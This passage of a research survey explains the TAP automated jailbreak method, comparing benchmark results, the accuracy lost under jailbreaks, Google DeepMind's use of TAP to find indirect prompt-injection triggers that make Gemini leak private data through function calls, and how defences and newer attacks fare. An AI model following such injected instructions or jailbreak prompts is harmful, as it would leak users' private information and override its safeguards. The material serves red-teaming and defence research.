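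The success rates are also far below those in the TAP paper, and the harder copyright requests explain only part of the difference. On the standard requests alone, TAP reached 41.7% against GPT-4-Turbo, about half of the original 84%. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues had replaced the closed models inside the attacks, including TAP's GPT-4 evaluator, with Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model. Swapping the evaluator had already lowered TAP's success rate in the original experiments.

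Another benchmark result suggests that this mattered a great deal. The researchers ran a version of TAP with GPT-4 as both target and evaluator, then tried the resulting prompts on other models. The prompts succeeded on 81.9% of the standard requests against GPT-4-Turbo, about twice the rate of the cheaper version that attacked it directly. The two versions differed in more than the evaluator, so the evaluator may not explain the whole gap. But the result shows that prompts from this version of TAP could score above 80% with a judge that wasn't used in the search.

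Reply length also makes results hard to compare across papers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a target generates could change success rates by up to 30% when replies were scored with a simple phrase check. They used 512 tokens, while the TAP experiments used 150, which is often too short for a complete answer.

### Are the answers correct?

A target can comply with a request and still get the answer wrong. HarmBench deliberately ignores such errors, so a faulty program still counts as a success if the model was clearly trying to write what was requested. That makes sense for testing whether a model refuses, but it is less useful for judging how much a jailbreak would help someone.

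Correctness is hard to measure on real harmful requests, because checking the answers takes expertise and few people have access to a version of the model without safety training. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, taken from school and competition mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They either told Llama 3.1 models to refuse the topic or trained them to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered its existing safety training. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak, including TAP, and checked the answers.

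The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{JTax}=\frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}.$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got an answer, so refusals don't count towards the tax. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 54% right when jailbroken, the tax is 40%.

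On the hardest competition problems, TAP cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by more than 40%. The model normally solved 44.5% of these, so it would have solved fewer than about 27% under TAP. The loss was larger still on grade-school problems, where PAIR's reached 91%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, TAP and PAIR both got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% across the jailbreaks tested. A success rate near 100% can therefore include many wrong answers.

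Rewriting the question seems a more likely cause of the loss than the refusal training, because some other jailbreaks restored almost all of the model's accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues told TAP's attacker to leave the core of each question unchanged, but the target still had to find the problem inside whatever story the attacker had built around it. Mathematics may be an especially severe test, since one misread number makes the answer wrong. Many harmful requests, such as one for a defamatory letter, have no single correct answer.

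Larger Llama models didn't lose less performance when jailbroken, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models can. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models using biology questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting. TAP wasn't one of the 28 jailbreaks. Most of them hid the question in a cipher, which a better model can decode more accurately. If TAP's attacker drops a detail from the question, even a very capable target can't recover it, so the loss under TAP may depend on the attacker as much as on the target.

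## How is TAP used now, and how does it fare against newer models?

Developers run TAP against their own models to look for weaknesses, and researchers use it as a baseline for new attacks. Testing tools such as garak include it. Google DeepMind has adapted TAP for a different kind of attack.

### Adapting TAP to test Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses TAP to study indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. For example, a user might ask Gemini to summarise their latest email, and that email might contain an attacker's instruction to send the attacker the user's passport number. An ordinary jailbreak test wouldn't cover this case because the user has asked for nothing harmful.

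The researchers call the hidden text a trigger. The attacker has to write it without knowing the private information or the rest of the conversation, so a good trigger works on many different users. TAP is therefore looking for a trigger $t$ that solves

$$\max_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{u,s}\big[A(M(u,s,t),\,s)\big],$$

where $u$ is the user's side of the conversation, $s$ is the private information and $M(u,s,t)$ is Gemini's response. $A$ equals 1 if the response calls the function the attacker wanted with $s$ in it, and 0 otherwise. The team estimated this average on invented conversations, each containing different private information.

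TAP's ten-point scale suits jailbreaks because a reply can be partly harmful, but an email either leaks the passport number or it doesn't. Shi and colleagues found that a judge had trouble ranking the failures, so they replaced it with edit distance, which is usually the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. TAP then favoured the triggers whose responses from Gemini were closest to the intended function call. A trigger that made Gemini call the right function but leave out the private information ranked above one that only produced a summary.

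Edit distance is an imperfect way to score triggers. Many triggers used a placeholder and told Gemini to replace it with the private information, but Gemini often copied the placeholder into the email. Such an email is only a few characters away from a successful one, but the researchers weren't sure whether these triggers were worth developing. A yes-or-no score was enough in the original experiments, though those searches were short and needed little ranking.

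The team first attacked a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences against prompt injection. They tried 12 combinations of private information, text format and function (sending an email or updating a calendar event). They measured the success rate as the share of 500 test conversations in which the best trigger worked. TAP's success rate exceeded 90% in nine of the 12 combinations and was higher than both of the other main attacks' in ten, although those attacks had access to the probabilities Gemini gave to possible responses. TAP's worst result was 12.4%, on password reset tokens in one email format, where another attack reached 86.4%.

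TAP took between 1,080 and 4,860 queries to find the best trigger. The researchers tested each candidate on 25 to 50 conversations, so a search with 2,700 queries tried only about 54 to 108 triggers. They put the cost of a highly successful trigger at under ten dollars.

### How the defences held up

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences on the calendar function with passport numbers, where TAP had succeeded 100% of the time. They first used triggers that TAP had found on the undefended model, then reran TAP with each defence in place so that the search could adapt to it.

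| Defence | How it works | Triggers found without it | Triggers found against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Describes such attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells Gemini, after the outside text, not to reveal private information | 1.2% | 10.8% |
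| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack succeeded | 18.0% | 26.0% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Checks whether the response obeys the outside text | 37.6% | 10.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Checks whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting to the defence raised TAP's success rate in six of the eight cases. It lowered the rate for the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier, possibly because those defences gave the search a poor signal. A real attacker could use either set of triggers, so the higher figure in each row better indicates the risk.

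The warning and the user-instruction classifier did best, but the warning could stop a user from deliberately sharing private information with someone they trust. The researchers also think the warning and the classifiers probably work better in this simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra function call, than they would against a more complex attack.

### Training Gemini to resist

For Gemini 2.5, the team added successful attacks to the training data. They used triggers from TAP and the other two attacks as seeds, had a model generate thousands of variations, and paired these with responses in which Gemini ignored the trigger and did what the user had asked. They also used reinforcement learning. They then ran all three attacks again on the new model, without external defences.

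| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but TAP's average fell by only 26, and it still succeeded almost every time on the calendar function. TAP's success there may be partly because the training data included the email function but not the calendar one. This can't be the full explanation, because Beam Search, which appends random tokens to its triggers, fell to zero on the calendar function.

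Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made the attacks written in natural language more effective. A model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. They had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and robustness had not improved as much as general ability. Newer versions were occasionally easier to attack. But Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in both ability and training, so comparing the two models can't separate the effects of each.

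The team also replayed 1,799 prompts containing triggers developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts' success rate fell from 92% to 18% on Gemini 2.5, so testing with them alone would have made the new model look much safer than it was against new TAP attacks. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate on the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. The team ran all these tests on the model alone, without the public product's further safeguards.

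### Two very different scores for TAP

TAP has produced very different results on newer models when used as a baseline for ordinary jailbreaks. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) tested TAP and PAIR on 20 models, using the standard HarmBench requests. It lists TAP as "TreeAttack" but cites the TAP paper as its source. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, October 2026) compared TAP with PAIR and with its own method, also called TRAP, on all 520 AdvBench requests. The two studies share four targets, but *OpenRT* used the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

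| Target | TAP, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh | PAIR, same study | TRAP, same study | TAP, Wang and colleagues | PAIR, same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 31.9% | 5.4% | 94.0% | – | – |
| Llama-4 Scout | 13.3% | 7.3% | 76.2% | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.3% | 2.7% | 84.4% | 47.0% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.2% | 8.7% | 97.9% | 80.5% | 93.0% |
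| GPT-4o mini | 17.3% | 4.8% | 45.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 0.8% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 84.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was not hard to jailbreak, despite the 4.2% result. TRAP reached 78.1% against it in the same study, and TAP reached 79.0% in the other.

The attacker model is a likely cause of the gap. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2, a large recent model. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh don't name the attacker they gave TAP, but say they ran the baselines with the settings from the baselines' original papers. For TAP, that would mean Vicuna-13B, which was small and dated by then. The requests and scoring rules also differed, though both studies used GPT-4o mini as the judge model. The zero for GPT-OSS-120B warrants particular caution, because TAP jailbroke the same model on 41% to 94% of requests in the experiments with five attackers described earlier.

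TRAP's lead over TAP also comes from an uneven comparison. TAP probably had the larger query budget, since its original settings allow up to 340 queries per request and TRAP could send at most ten. But TRAP had the advantage of starting with a collection of successful attacks, carrying what it learned from one request to the next, and being scored by the same judge that guided its search. On a smaller set of 52 requests, TRAP without the collection still succeeded on 23.1% against GPT-4o mini and at least 65% against five other targets, so the collection explains only part of its success.

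### Nine judges, different winners

To check how much their ranking depended on the judge, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh used nine judges to score the replies that five attacks had obtained from DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral-7B on 30 requests. TRAP came first with the judge that had guided its search, but the order changed with other judges, and no attack came first with all nine.

The researchers also had three people label a set of replies without seeing the automated verdicts. By majority vote, 45.8% were jailbreaks. TAP's own judge classified 29.2% as jailbreaks and the judge used for the main results 32.5%, while a check for refusal phrases counted 79.2%. To compare accuracy, the researchers averaged the share of real jailbreaks and the share of failed attempts that each judge labeled correctly. GPT-5.2 and HarmBench's classifier both scored about 0.92, TAP's judge 0.80 and the main judge 0.74.

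The judges taken from PAIR and TAP both used GPT-4 with the same scoring instructions, yet one gave a particular reply 10 out of 10 and the other gave it 1.

### Does the tree still help?

Across the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, TAP averaged 57% and PAIR 76%. PAIR did better on 17 of them, the reverse of the original result. A stronger attacker may drift off topic less often, which would leave fewer prompts for TAP's filter to remove, but the study didn't test this. TAP's prompts against GPT-5.2 were varied, so a lack of diversity doesn't seem to explain its low success on that model.

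TAP's lowest success rates were 8.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11.0% on GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. Other attacks succeeded much more often on these two models. X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating models and multi-turn conversations, reached 47.5% and 75.5%, respectively. EvoSynth, which evolves attack programs instead of individual prompts, reached 74.0% and 99.0%.

The original TAP experiments had no baseline of prompts written without feedback. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) added one and introduced a new method, also called Red-TTT. Each method could write 120 prompts per request, using attackers based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The table averages results across three ways of producing the prompts, on HarmBench's standard requests.

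| Target | TAP | PAIR | Independent prompts | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.2% | 9.7% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.5% | 14.0% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.7% | 18.3% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

Independent prompts beat TAP by a wide margin on every target. The budget counted every prompt the attacker wrote, including those TAP's filter removed, but that alone can't explain the gap. On Llama-3-8B, TAP did no better than a single attempt, which succeeded 8.7% of the time. A search with 120 chances should do much better than that unless it stops early or picks the wrong prompt. A judge that counts failed replies as successes could cause both problems, as the cheap evaluators did in the original experiments.

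The results may therefore reflect this version of TAP as much as tree search in general. They do show that feedback doesn't always help. A small attacker model may learn little from a long record of failures, and rewriting a bad prompt can be worse than starting again, as earlier work on PAIR had found.

### What newer attacks add

TAP carries nothing over from one request to the next, and its attacker's weights never change. TRAP keeps a tree of 164 general strategies and adjusts its preference for each one based on the results. It keeps those preferences across requests, so later attacks benefit from earlier results.

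Red-TTT changes the attacker's weights during the attack. It writes eight prompts, scores the replies and adjusts a small set of added weights to make the most successful kinds of prompt more likely. It does this 15 times, then resets the weights for the next request. In one test on Llama-3-8B, independent sampling needed about 17 times as many prompts to match it. But the method is sensitive to its settings. In the same test, its success rate was 66%, and most changes to a single component lowered it to about 50% or less, roughly what independent sampling achieved.

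### Using TAP to check a defence

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in turn, so that the defender faced an attacker that kept changing. They then tested the defender on automated attacks not used in its training, including TAP.

The method tries to prevent two problems. An attacker in this kind of training tends to settle on a few tricks, so DACE rewards it for covering more of a grid of 12 types of harm and 10 styles of attack. A defender can also forget how to resist old attacks while it learns to resist new ones. DACE therefore saves successful attacks and replays the ones that still look dangerous. If an attack has succeeded $s$ times and failed $f$ times, its estimated chance of working is

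$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

A newly saved attack has one success and no failures, which gives an estimated success rate of two-thirds. Both counts shrink a little every round, so old results matter less and the attack becomes worth testing again.

| Defender | TAP, before → after | PAIR, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% → 33.4% | 44.4% → 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.7% → 25.6% | 31.9% → 12.5% |
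| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% → 10.0% | 37.2% → 7.2% |

DACE cut TAP's success rate by about half on the Qwen models and by more than three-quarters on Llama. The success rates without DACE come from an earlier paper whose test procedure Yu and colleagues followed, so differences between runs may account for some of the drop. The training had little effect on how often the models answered harmless questions that sounded dangerous. On Llama, for example, the rate went from 90.8% to 89.4%.

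TAP beat PAIR on all three models, both before and after training, even though the tests used the same OpenRT software in which PAIR had usually won. The defence helped less against longer attacks. When X-Teaming could try ten strategies over several turns, the defence lowered its success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 94.9% to 79.1%.
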